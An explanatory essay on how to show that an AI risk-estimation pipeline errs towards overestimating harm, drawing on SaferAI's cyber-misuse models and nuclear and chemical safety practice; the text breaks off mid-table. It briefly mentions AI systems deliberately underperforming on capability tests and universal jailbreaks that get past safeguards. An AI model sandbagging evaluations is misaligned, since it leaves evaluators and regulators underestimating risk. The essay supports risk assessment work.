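# How to show that an AI risk estimate errs on the side of overestimating risk

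## What a conservative risk estimate is and how AI risks are estimated

An AI risk estimate is a figure for the harm that an AI system may cause or help people to cause, such as the expected yearly loss from cyberattacks once criminals have access to the system. Developers want such figures when they decide whether to release a system, and regulators have begun to ask for them. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most capable models to estimate and model "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods. Specialists do not yet agree on what they are.

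A risk pipeline is the whole procedure for estimating the risk from an AI system, including threat scenarios, tests of the system, software, assumptions and a good deal of judgement. A pipeline is conservative when its estimate is unlikely to be below the true risk. Conservatism is a property of the pipeline across all the AI systems and deployments it is meant for. A single overestimate is little evidence that a pipeline is conservative, since a careless one can overestimate risk by luck.

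### From a threat scenario to a yearly loss

SaferAI, a research organisation, has published its method for estimating AI risks in enough detail to follow from start to finish. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

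The team first listed possible scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack method. The example lists in the methodology paper give 560 combinations, which is far too many to model, so the team favoured attacks that had been carried out before and dropped scenarios that were implausible, nearly identical to others or little affected by AI. One of the nine remaining scenarios is ransomware against small businesses, in which attackers break in through software exposed to the internet, copy and encrypt the victim's data, and demand payment.

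Each scenario then breaks into four factors: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The third factor is the hardest to judge whole, so the team split it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics such as gaining entry, running code and spreading through a network. An attack succeeds only if every step does. Its probability is therefore the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success so far:

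P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

Five steps at even odds already bring the overall probability down to about 0.03. The team first estimated all these numbers for a world without useful AI, which serves as the baseline, using incident data, police and industry statistics, and an expert's review.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues next measured AI systems' hacking skill with two capability tests. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and took the hardest one a system could solve as the measure of its skill. For their "state of the art" in October 2025, they used one system that solved 55% of Cybench and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench.

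No dataset links a puzzle score to the probability of a successful ransomware attack, so the team relied on expert judgment. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated the value of each factor in the ransomware scenario, assuming that the attackers have an AI system that can do every task up to a given one. Each expert considered ten factors at five levels of skill. For each combination, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model to play five different experts and had one human expert check the results for implausible values.

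The last step is to calculate the total. Software fits a probability distribution to each estimate. In a Monte Carlo simulation, it then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The average of these products is the expected yearly loss in dollars. This is the figure of merit, the single quantity on which a decision would rest.

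The risk estimate depends heavily on how test scores are converted into factors. When Murray and colleagues ran the ransomware scenario with both human experts and a language model as estimators, the experts' estimates produced a larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times larger, though the test scores were the same. In two other scenarios, the expected loss fell when attackers gained state-of-the-art AI. One cause was the language model's prediction that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. The other was that its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the high tail and lowered the average regardless of how AI affects attackers.

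Stripped to its arithmetic, the calculation fits on one line. Imagine 100 criminal groups that make 10 attempts each a year, succeed with probability 0.02, and cause a loss of $0.5M per success:

100 × 10 × 0.02 × $0.5M = $10M a year.

If the groups gain access to an AI system that raises the probability of success to 0.03 and changes nothing else, thirty attacks succeed instead of twenty, and the yearly loss rises by $5M to $15M. This increase in harm from access to the AI system is called uplift. The invented example is simpler than SaferAI's pipeline only in that it has no error bars and AI changes just one factor, whereas in the pipeline AI may change all four.

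### Conservative, best-estimate and worst-case figures

*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a Safety Directors Forum guide for the UK nuclear industry, defines conservatism as the use of models, data and assumptions that one would expect to give a result on the safe side of the best estimate. In its example, the best estimate of a worker's radiation dose in an accident may be 15 millisieverts (mSv), and the conservative estimate 60 mSv. Calling a figure worst-case goes further and implies that no credible case is worse. An optimism is a choice that pushes the result to the unsafe side.

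The best estimate for the 100 groups is $15M. If their true probability of success is unlikely to exceed 0.05, the conservative estimate is $25M. If there is no plausible scenario in which it exceeds 0.1, the worst-case estimate is $50M.

"Best estimate" can mean the average, the middle value or the most likely value, and these differ when a quantity has a long upper tail. The Forum's guide describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with an average activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels, in which the most active consignment so far had 29. The guide recommends using the average because the most likely value can be well below it when the tail is that long. Most AI pipelines estimate expected yearly harm, which is already an average, so the meaning of "best estimate" is clear for them. That average is still hard to estimate in practice because a few rare disasters may dominate it.

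The label on an estimate can also be misleading. One nuclear operator routinely produced both a worst-case and a best-estimate dose, which differed by a factor of about 200 for doses from material taken into the body. A review found that the "best estimate" contained so many cautious assumptions that it was a suitable conservative estimate by itself.

With AI, underestimating risk is the more worrying mistake. The guide's definition measures conservatism from the best estimate, "where known". Suppose analysts' best estimate of the 100 groups' yearly loss is $15M, they add a margin to reach $25M, and the true loss is $40M. Their $25M figure is conservative by that definition but still too low. Experts who disagree tenfold about the same test scores also have no well-known best estimate to measure from, so for AI the standard has to be the true risk, even though it is hard to determine.

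The word "conservative" can mislead in this literature. Murray and colleagues call their language-model estimators "more conservative" than the human experts because the estimators predict less uplift. A forecaster may well use the word that way for a modest claim, but in safety analysis, leaning toward lower estimates of uplift is optimistic.

### Why err on the high side

Overestimates are preferable when the estimate is used to rule out a danger. If the estimate is at or above the true risk and below the limit, the true risk is also below the limit. An underestimate can be below the limit even when the true risk is above it. A best estimate has the same problem near the limit. If the true risk is as likely to be above the estimate as below it, a system that only just passes has nearly an even chance of exceeding the limit.

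In the nuclear example, the choice between the best estimate and the conservative one can affect which kind of analysis an accident gets. The Forum's guide mentions 20 mSv to a worker as a threshold above which an accident calls for the stricter kind. The best estimate of 15 mSv is below that threshold, and the conservative estimate of 60 mSv is above it. An analyst who used only the best estimate might report that the dose is below the threshold despite a substantial chance that it is higher.

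A conservative estimate above the limit does not show that the system is dangerous, because the excess may come from the conservative assumptions. If the limit is $20M, the conservative estimate of $25M for the 100 groups exceeds it, although the best estimate of $15M does not. The developer then has to refine the analysis, restrict the system or hold it back. Overestimating risk can also lead to unnecessary safeguards. The Safety Directors Forum describes a site that overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out. When staff tested it by bringing up the fuel, the door still opened because the dose rate was too low to trigger the interlock or to be a safety concern.

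An overestimate is unsuitable for some purposes. For example, someone choosing which of two defences to pay for needs realistic figures for both.

Raw capability scores tend to underestimate risk, so they are a poor substitute for a conservative estimate. A score measures what an AI system achieved with the tools and computing time the testers gave it, not the most that anyone could get out of it. Murray and colleagues told their experts to count a task as something a system can do if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. A system that solves a harder task half the time falls below that threshold, but an attacker who can make three independent tries and can tell when one has worked will succeed 87.5% of the time. Murray and colleagues also warn that if testers fail to bring out what a system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, the risk estimates for all the scenarios will be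 too low together.

Scores also don't measure the likelihood or size of harm, so *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes them as inputs to a risk model, not its output. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents software that runs each benchmark question in several versions and lets the user switch between the average and the "worst-case" result. This helps show how fragile a rating is, but the "worst case" is only the worst result among the versions tested. An untested version could give a worse result, and the score doesn't put an upper limit on harm in the world.

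### A conservative pipeline, a cautious threshold and a safe system

People who call an assessment "conservative" may mean that the estimate was high, that the limit on acceptable risk was low, or that the AI system was harmless. Standard risk management separates the first two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which works out likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which decides whether the result is acceptable. How conservatively the risk is estimated is part of the analysis, while the limit is part of the evaluation and reflects how much harm a society or a company will accept.

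A strict threshold can compensate for a pipeline that underestimates risk. For example, if the true yearly loss with AI is $30M, the threshold is $20M and the pipeline's estimate is $15M, the system passes when it should fail. If a regulator halves the threshold to $10M, the system correctly fails, but it would still have passed if the estimate had been $8M. Unless the regulator knows how far below the true loss the estimate can fall, they can only choose a strict enough threshold by luck. A regulator who does know this could correct the pipeline instead.

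Whether a pipeline is conservative is also separate from whether the AI system is safe. A pipeline that estimates $60M in yearly harm for a system that actually causes $40M is conservative, but the system is still dangerous. Likewise, a careless assessment doesn't make a harmless system dangerous. Certifying a pipeline as conservative would therefore provide no evidence about an AI system's safety until someone ran the pipeline on that system and compared the result with a limit.

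### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

Mature industries use two styles of safety analysis, which treat conservatism differently. Deterministic analysis applies deliberately pessimistic assumptions, some of them prescribed by nuclear regulators, to a fixed set of accidents. The result is a pass if the outcome stays within a limit and a fail otherwise. Probabilistic analysis aims for a realistic profile of the risk by covering as many credible accidents as it can, giving each a frequency and a consequence, and adding them up. The Safety Directors Forum says that deterministic analysis, which UK practice calls design basis analysis, must be conservative, while probabilistic analysis should normally use best estimates. If analysts make pessimistic assumptions in some parts of a probabilistic study and realistic ones in others, the pessimistic parts look like the biggest risks, and money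 goes to reducing the wrong risks.

The division is less strict in practice. Even within design basis analysis, UK regulators ask for best-estimate frequencies for faults that start inside the plant and conservative frequencies only for natural hazards.

A deterministic test of the invented AI system might assume that one criminal group has the system with every safeguard removed and succeeds at each step where AI could help, then check whether the damage stays under a stated cap. This test would not use the figure 0.03. The $15M calculation is probabilistic because it needs all 100 groups and their real odds. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors all combine deterministic and probabilistic methods. They want the AI sector to do the same, but concede that strong deterministic guarantees are hard to give for systems whose inner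 workings nobody fully understands.

SaferAI's pipeline is probabilistic, with a few pessimistic assumptions of the kind used in deterministic analysis. Its cyber scenarios give attackers complete access to the AI system's dangerous abilities and leave out any new defences, which raises the estimate. SaferAI also names omissions that lower it, such as rare catastrophic losses and routes of attack outside the scenarios. Nobody has shown whether the combined effect is to overestimate or underestimate the risk. A conservative estimate of expected yearly harm needs the structure of a probabilistic study, with enough pessimistic assumptions in the right places to keep the total from falling below the true value.

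### Whether anyone has certified an AI risk pipeline

As of October 2026, no regulator, standards body or auditor appears to have certified any AI risk pipeline as conservative. A developer could hold a private assessment of that kind, but the published record makes this unlikely. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, still list validation among the field's open questions, and there is little data on actual harms to check a pipeline against. SaferAI's team does not claim that its own figures are conservative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0% both for third-party validation of its risk models and for defining a risk-modelling method that a third party could validate.

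## Stating the claim and choosing how to build in conservatism

Before anyone can certify a pipeline as conservative, they need a claim that evidence could show to be false. "This pipeline errs on the high side" is too vague, because it leaves open which AI systems it covers and how often the pipeline may be wrong. A testable version is:

For every case x in the domain of use, P(R(x) ≤ U(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

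A case is one AI system in one deployment over one period. The domain of use is the systems, deployments, threats and dates that the claim covers. R(x) is the true figure of merit for case x, U(x) is the pipeline's estimate of it, and α is the largest acceptable chance that U(x) is below R(x). With α = 0.05, U(x) is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on R(x).

The true risk R(x) is fixed but unknown, so the probability in this claim describes variation in the pipeline's output, U(x). That output would vary if the developer picked other test questions, hired other experts or reran the simulation. The claim is that at least 95% of those repetitions would give a figure no lower than R(x).

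The words "for every case" make the claim much harder to meet. Suppose a pipeline overestimates the risk from 95 weak chatbots and underestimates the risk from 5 strong hacking agents. It avoids underestimating risk 95% of the time, but it fails in the cases that matter most. Even a pipeline that meets the claim will sometimes underestimate risk. If it assesses 20 systems, with an independent 5% chance of underestimating each, the chance of at least one underestimate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that none of the 20 figures is an underestimate can ask for α = 0.0025 for each.

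### What "true" means for an event that may never happen

For common harms, the true value is easy to define. The 100 criminal groups make 1,000 attempts a year, so their true probability of success is the share that would succeed over many such years. But an AI-assisted pandemic may happen once or never. If an analyst puts its probability at 1 in 10,000 a year, the estimate could be far too low even if the year passes without a pandemic, and a pandemic wouldn't prove it wrong.

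An analyst can define the true probability as the frequency in a class of similar cases. The analyst then has to choose the class, and the frequency for "groups that have attempted a biological attack" differs from the frequency for "all violent groups". The newest AI systems may have no similar cases.

The true value could also be defined as the figure that a fuller assessment would produce, such as the average estimate of a panel ten times as large with access to every test record. An auditor could compare the pipeline's estimates with the larger panel's on a sample of cases, but would only learn whether they match. If the same route of attack is missing from both assessments, both figures are too low.

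Nuclear regulators avoid much of the difficulty by using a measure other than the probability of an accident. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (§ 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires operators to calculate how hot the metal tubes around a US reactor's fuel would get if a coolant pipe broke, regardless of how likely a break is. Engineers can check the calculated temperature against experiments without waiting for an accident. A comparable measure for AI is the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the system's help. Such a measure is the best choice where one exists, because people can observe the result, but a separate argument has to link success in the trial to harm in the world.

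A high-confidence upper bound can also be lower than the average risk when the risk is probably zero but might be large. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), imagine a chemical that has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving cancer to 1 in 1,000 people for each year of exposure. If confidence means degree of belief, as it must when nobody can repeat the assessment, an analyst could report a risk of zero with 95% confidence, even though the average over the two possibilities is 1 in 20,000 per year. Some AI risks may be similar, since a system could easily add nothing to an attacker's chances but might add a great deal. In such cases, the pipeline needs either an α smaller than the probability of the bad possibility or a rule that the reported figure is never below the average.

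### What to fix before testing starts

Analysts who can adjust the claim after they see the results can make almost any pipeline look conservative, so they should fix its terms in advance. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what some of these terms look like for AI. They set out how an imaginary developer could argue that an AI assistant's safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse below a threshold. The developer would need to fix:

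- The figure of merit, with its unit and period. Expected yearly loss and the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year are different quantities, and a pipeline can overestimate one while underestimating the other.
- The domain of use. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so their argument puts no limit on what a well-funded group could do.
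- The version of the pipeline. In the Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear "evaluation model" includes the computer programs, the assumptions, the parameter values, the handling of inputs and outputs, and any analysis outside the programs. For AI, the version would also have to cover the choice of experts, the prompts and the rule for combining answers.
- The test budget, meaning the hours, attempts and computing time that testers spend on each system. Without a fixed budget, a developer could stop as soon as the results looked reassuring.
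- The expiry date. Clymer and colleagues bound the risk one month ahead, because they assume that the developer can fix or restrict the system within a month of spotting a problem. In their simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any request. Both periods are illustrative, and a faster kind of attack would need a shorter one.

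### Assumptions that a regulator prescribes

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and a reactor loses the water that cools its fuel. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so emergency pumps have to flood the core to keep the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, from exceeding the limit of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Since 1974, operators have been able to show that they meet this limit by following the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*, which prescribes much of the calculation.

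Under Appendix K, analysts assume that the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error. They take the heat from decaying fission products to be 1.2 times the values in a 1971 standard, and they assume the most damaging single failure of the emergency equipment. When water refills the core at less than an inch a second, they must assume that only steam cools the fuel. If the calculated temperature stays below 2,200 °F under these assumptions, the design meets the limit.

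This approach is simple to review, since an inspector checks whether the analyst used the right assumptions and doesn't have to debate each one. It requires the regulator to know already which errors matter and which direction is pessimistic. The 2% power margin shows how well this can work when an assumption corresponds to a measurable error. Travers (2000), then executive director of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked the commissioners in *Final Rule* to relax the margin so that some plants could make small, profitable increases in power. Analysts may now use a smaller margin if they show that it still covers the instruments' error.

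AI regulators could prescribe some assumptions today, such as that attackers have the system with every safeguard removed. They could not justify a multiplier like 1.2 for uplift, because there is no standard table of uplift values to apply it to. Any multiplier they chose would also quickly become outdated, whereas the heat from decaying fission products has not changed since 1971.

Prescribed assumptions can include optimistic ones. NRC engineers Bajorek, Lauben and Meyer (2002) told a public meeting that staff who updated Appendix K, which had by then been in force for 28 years, would also consider its "recognized non-conservatisms".

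A prescribed model can also be accepted as conservative when nobody knows how conservative it is. In 1977 the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering published *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, which recalculated the accident for one of the company's designs. Its engineers kept the basic licensing programs but made selected parameters less pessimistic than licensing required. They explained that the licensing model was unsuitable for predicting what would happen, and that a quantitative assessment of its conservatism was "unavailable". Their recalculation could not fully supply one, because comparing two models does not show how far either is from reality.

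The licensing model could still satisfy the formal claim, which requires U(x) to be high enough but doesn't require anyone to know how far it is above R(x). But if the margin is unknown, nobody can tell when it has run out. The Safety Directors Forum describes cases in which people respond to one unexpected finding after another by pointing to the same conservatism, until they have used it up and the overall argument becomes optimistic. An AI developer who answers each newly discovered jailbreak with "but we assumed a very skilled attacker" could make the same mistake.

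### Bounding values that the analyst chooses

Where no regulator has prescribed an assumption, analysts can choose their own bounding value, an input at or beyond the unfavourable end of its credible range. Choosing one is hard even with good data. Of the Safety Directors Forum's 10,000 consignments of waste, 90% are below 2.0 gigabecquerels and 99% are below 3.4, but the most active is far above that. An analyst who uses the highest value so far may have to redo the work when a more active consignment arrives. A bound of 2.0 is more than six times the average, but one consignment in ten will exceed it. The Forum suggests treating the top 1% as a separate case, with extra safeguards if staff can tell which containers they are. An AI developer could likewise assess the few most capable attackers separately, so that one bound doesn't have to cover every attacker.

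The approach depends on the analyst's judgement, which can overestimate or underestimate the risk. One safety analyst learned that a facility had two fires in ten years, but argued that they would not happen again because staff had taken preventive steps. The analyst used a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, when the record suggested about 1 in 5. The steps may well have helped, but nothing in the account justifies a 2,000-fold reduction, and other causes of fire remained.

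AI developers can already choose bounding values, since all they need is an argument for each one. Clymer and colleagues outline an argument that relies heavily on such choices. The developer hires testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for and pays them large sums to get past the safeguards. These choices are plausibly conservative, and the developer can document them. The rest of the argument has weaker support. Clymer and colleagues list only "expert assessment" as evidence that the risk model's assumptions and parameters are conservative.

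Whether a choice is conservative can depend on one uncertain assumption. In the developer's tests, staff patch the safeguards after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, while in real use they patch only every 24 hours. More frequent patching makes the safeguards stronger in the tests than in real use, which would normally lead to an underestimate of the risk. Clymer and colleagues count the change as conservative because experts judge that novices wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the more frequent patching biases the risk estimate downwards.

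### A best estimate plus its uncertainty

Since 1988, US reactor operators have had an alternative to Appendix K: they may calculate the accident as realistically as they can, estimate how wrong the calculation could be, and show a "high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988) that years of research had shown the old method to be very conservative, and that the method was restricting some plants unnecessarily. The commission kept Appendix K as an option. Of the 21 commenters who addressed how long to keep it, 17 wanted it kept indefinitely, some because operators who would gain nothing from a realistic analysis would otherwise have to pay for one.

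The guidance that followed, the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), calls for a model that predicts the average of the experimental data instead of an upper bound on it. Analysts who leave out a physical effect should normally widen the uncertainty instead of shifting the answer in the safe direction. Because most test rigs are much smaller than a reactor, they then compare the model with experiments of different sizes. They also add the uncertainty from fuel, equipment and starting conditions. Finally, they calculate a temperature that the true temperature has a 95% probability of staying below, and compare it with the limit. The NRC chose 95% mainly for consistency with other engineering practice.

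Suppose the best estimate is 1,800 °F and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 210 °F. The 95% bound is 1.645 standard deviations above the best estimate:

1,800 + 1.645 × 210 ≈ 2,145 °F.

This is below the limit of 2,200 °F. But the NRC recognises that the true distribution is unknown, so the simple method in its guide uses two standard deviations. That raises the bound to 1,800 + 2 × 210 = 2,220 °F, and the design fails. A reviewer can see how much conservatism this method adds and question it, whereas Appendix K spreads its conservatism across dozens of assumptions.

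More realistic estimates also let operators use up safety margin. Commissioner Asselstine pointed out that the 1988 change would allow 5% to 10% more radioactive material to be available for release in a meltdown. The NRC's staff studied a 5% increase in power and judged the extra risk negligible. The commission declined to add an explicit safety factor on top of the uncertainty analysis.

SaferAI's pipeline somewhat resembles this method but lacks the experiments. AI developers can calculate the statistical error in a test score and collect ranges from experts, but the spread of expert opinion measures how much the experts disagree, not how wrong they are. If all nine experts share a mistaken belief about how criminals use AI, the simulation will produce a range around the wrong value. The NRC could rely on this method because it could check the models against 14 years of research done since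 the 1974 rules.

A mixture is therefore the most defensible option for AI at present. The NRC's guide allows a conservative component in a realistic model when analysts can find only an upper bound on that component's uncertainty. In a cyber pipeline, police and insurance records may support a best estimate, with measured uncertainty, of the number of attacks and the size of past losses. Uplift has no comparable record, so it needs a bounding value, and regulators could require analysts to assume that safeguards fail. The analyst still has to show that the combination meets the formal claim, because multiplying pessimistic inputs can greatly overstate the total, and a single optimistic input can outweigh several cautious ones.

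### What excessive conservatism costs

One commenter told the NRC in 1988 that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms and that the new rule would only save money. The commission answered in the Federal Register that large margins had served the public well in 1974, when uncertainty was great, but that keeping them would now use resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It conceded that the benefit of shifting those resources was hard to quantify.

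Two years earlier, Nichols and Zeckhauser had made a sharper version of the argument about how US agencies estimated cancer risks. They mainly objected that the agencies exaggerated some risks more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and analysts overestimate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B then appears 2.5 times as dangerous as A. If a regulator bans B and people use A instead, more people get cancer.

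The exaggeration tends to be greatest where knowledge is poorest, because the upper end of a wide range is further from its middle. It can also grow with the amount of testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used results from the most sensitive animal tested, so testing another species could raise the estimate but never lower it. Similarly, if developers report the worst result from any version of a test, the most thoroughly tested AI system will tend to look the most dangerous. If a regulator then blocks that system, its users may switch to a rival that has been examined less closely.

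Estimating one risk more cautiously than another could have blocked a valuable safety measure in the 1980s, when the EPA proposed to cut lead in petrol. Critics objected that the change might increase benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher. For lead, it counted only effects documented near then-current levels, and its figure for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The rule survived partly because the two estimates were so far apart. Even the pessimistic benzene estimate was under four cancers a year from service stations, while the lead estimate included up to 5,000 deaths.

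Conservatism can also waste effort or create new hazards, and the gamma interlock on the fuel ramp was a fairly harmless example. At another site described in the Safety Directors Forum's guide, specialists said they could not prove that stored material would stay sealed if the ventilation failed. Safety staff therefore assumed it would leak and spent weeks on an analysis that called for an extra fan, a backup generator and restrictions on maintenance. A more detailed heat calculation then showed that a leak was not reasonably possible. Elsewhere, designers gave a tank of radioactive liquid four cooling coils to handle the greatest possible heat. The coils cooled the liquid too much, so staff shut two of them down. Reviewers later realised that a disused coil could leak, fill with radioactive liquid and carry it outside the shielding when someone turned the coil back on.

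People may also stop believing the figures. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected officials to discount estimates from assessors who "always cry wolf", and Clymer and colleagues use the same phrase to warn that overly conservative AI evaluations could burden companies unnecessarily. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Break With Reality*, for example, the Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group, attacks a draft NRC method that, on its reading, assumes a reactor has its worst possible accident every year for 40 years. Whether or not that reading is fair, one assumption that looks impossible gave critics a reason to dismiss the whole method. However, a senior US workplace-safety official argues in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* that Congress may be wrong to accuse risk experts of being overcautious.

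These objections are strongest when someone has to rank hazards or choose between alternatives. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare their probably harmless chemical with another that is certain to give cancer to 1 in 10,000 people a year. A cautious analyst who assumes the worst about the uncertain chemical would choose the known carcinogen and double the expected number of cancers. The objections are weaker when a regulator only asks whether a risk is below a limit, because an overestimate can then cause, at worst, a costly false alarm.

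### Publishing a best estimate beside the conservative figure

One remedy is to publish both figures, so that regulators can use the best estimate to rank hazards and the conservative figure to check the limit. For chemicals A and B, accurate best estimates would rank the two risks correctly. The Safety Directors Forum suggests that a best-estimate analysis may also help to show how much conservatism a safety case contains.

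The remedy only works if the second figure is a best estimate. The nuclear operator whose two dose figures differed by a factor of 200 had a "best estimate" that was already conservative, and Combustion Engineering relaxed only selected assumptions in its realistic model. Estimates of AI uplift can differ tenfold between estimators, so two estimators' best estimates could be further apart than one estimator's best and conservative figures.

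Nichols and Zeckhauser think that a range of estimates is not enough, because it leaves officials to choose among widely different numbers with no scientific basis for the choice. They want assessors to state how likely each estimate is to be correct, and officials to act on the average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000.

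The average is about a fifth of the conservative figure and nearly twice the most likely one. Averaging is the right way to compare hazards when the assessors' probabilities are sound. But if the chance of the higher risk is really 50%, the average is 5.5 in 100,000, almost three times the reported figure. AI assessors have little track record by which to judge their probabilities, so an average alone is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

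Publishing both estimates is still worthwhile if the developer and regulator agree beforehand what each is for. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release a system will cite the lower estimate and its critics will cite the higher one. Both estimates need to use the same figure of merit and cover the same domain of use. The developer should also explain which assumptions account for the gap, since a wide gap may only mean that the best estimate is too low.

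## Listing the parts and finding which way each error pushes

A developer who combines best estimates with bounding values has to know whether each choice raises or lowers the final risk estimate. This is often hard to guess, because an assumption that is cautious for one figure of merit can be optimistic for another, and a formula can overestimate risk under some conditions and underestimate it under others. Analysts need to list the pipeline's parts, rank them, record the direction of each likely error, and then run the calculation to check those directions.

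### Listing every part and assumption

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) write in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that many AI assessments don't document their assumptions, even though one failed assumption may invalidate the whole result.

Some important assumptions are easy to mistake for routine arithmetic. In SaferAI's cyber pipeline, one step of an attack may involve several techniques, and Murray and colleagues combine them under one of three rules. The attacker may need all of them to work, may try them all and need only one to work, or may have to pick one. If two techniques each work 30% of the time, independently of each other, the step succeeds 9% of the time under the first rule, 51% under the second and 30% under the third. An analyst who applies the wrong rule can be wrong by a factor of more than five, even if the experts' estimates are perfect.

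The same pipeline has other assumptions that belong on the list:

- The team sometimes treats early steps, such as scouting the target, as certain to succeed, and counts failures there as fewer attempts.
- It measures harm only in dollars, though an attack on infrastructure can kill people.
- It ranks Cybench puzzles by how long the fastest human team took, though some puzzles are slow because they are tedious.
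- Neither of its two benchmarks tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The team assumes that skill at hacking tasks says something about skill at deception.

A practical way to find entries for the list is to work backwards from the final figure and include each number and rule that a competent analyst could have chosen differently.

### Ranking the parts by influence and by how well people understand them

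A list of several hundred entries is too long to investigate evenly. Reactor engineers use a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), in which experts list the physical processes that could matter in an accident. The NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* explains that experts rank each item by its significance for safety and by how much is known about it. Items that are highly significant but poorly understood should get attention first. Regulatory Guide 1.203, announced in the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006) notice, advises companies on how to develop and assess evaluation models. Its companion for the agency's own reviewers, the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), requires a structured ranking and accepts a PIRT as one way to produce it.

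Influence always means influence on a particular figure of merit, so engineers have to choose the figure before they rank anything. The 100 criminal groups show why. AI raises their probability of success from 0.02 to 0.03 and the yearly loss from $10M to $15M, an uplift of $5M. A 10% rise in each input has these effects:

| Input | Change in yearly loss with AI | Change in uplift |
|---|---|---|
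| Number of groups | +10% | +10% |
| Attempts per group | +10% | +10% |
| Probability of success with AI | +10% | +30% |
| Probability of success without AI | none | −20% |
| Damage per success | +10% | +10% |

The probability of success without AI is the second most influential input to an estimate of uplift, but it has no effect on an estimate of yearly loss. A small error in that probability, or in the probability of success with AI, becomes a large error in the uplift estimate.

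*Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, by Hanson, Wilson and colleagues, shows how much work a careful ranking takes. It examines what would happen if a coolant pipe broke clean through at a US government reactor at Savannah River. Three panels worked separately, sharing little beyond design information and data: an advisory group from universities, laboratories and industry, a team of senior safety analysts, and staff from the site's own laboratory. Each panel scored every process from 1 to 9 for its importance to the safety criterion. The advisory group then compared the three tables and settled most differences by technical argument. Where the panels still disagreed, it kept the disputed process on the list and gave it the highest rank any panel had proposed.

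About 27% of the processes scored 5 or more, so the engineers could concentrate on those. The ranking also changed during the accident. Pump performance scored 5 in the first two seconds, when the danger is unstable flow, and pump performance and degradation scored 7 later, when the emergency cooling takes over. The NRC's reviewers also expect a separate ranking for each class of accident. An AI developer would need one ranking for ransomware and another for biological weapons, even if both pipelines use the same software.

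AI developers could copy this procedure today. One panel might come from the developer's testing team, one from outside AI researchers, and one from people who investigate the crime in question. The rule for disputes is especially useful for AI because experts disagree so much. If the highest rank turns out to be wrong, the only downside is some extra investigation.

But a ranking is still opinion. The NRC warns that early rounds of ranking can be subjective and should be repeated as experiments and calculations come in. Its reviewers may run their own calculations to see whether a company has ranked something too low. A process ranked too low may be modeled too crudely, because the agency accepts cruder models for unimportant processes. Experts also can't rank a process that nobody thought of, so the estimate needs a separate allowance for unidentified failures.

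### Recording the direction, size and evidence

A PIRT shows analysts where to look for errors, but they need a register of errors to record whether each one makes the estimate too high or too low. An error pushes the estimate up if correcting it would lower the estimate, and down if correcting it would raise the estimate.

The table below shows common errors in a pipeline that estimates harm from misuse and treats higher test scores as a sign of higher risk. The numbers are invented.

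| Error | Pushes the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Down | A system solves a task on 2% of tries. Ten tries have an 18% chance of revealing this, but an attacker who makes 200 has a 98% chance of success. |
| Refusals scored as inability | Down | A system solves 40 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 40%, but it solved 57% of the tasks it attempted. |
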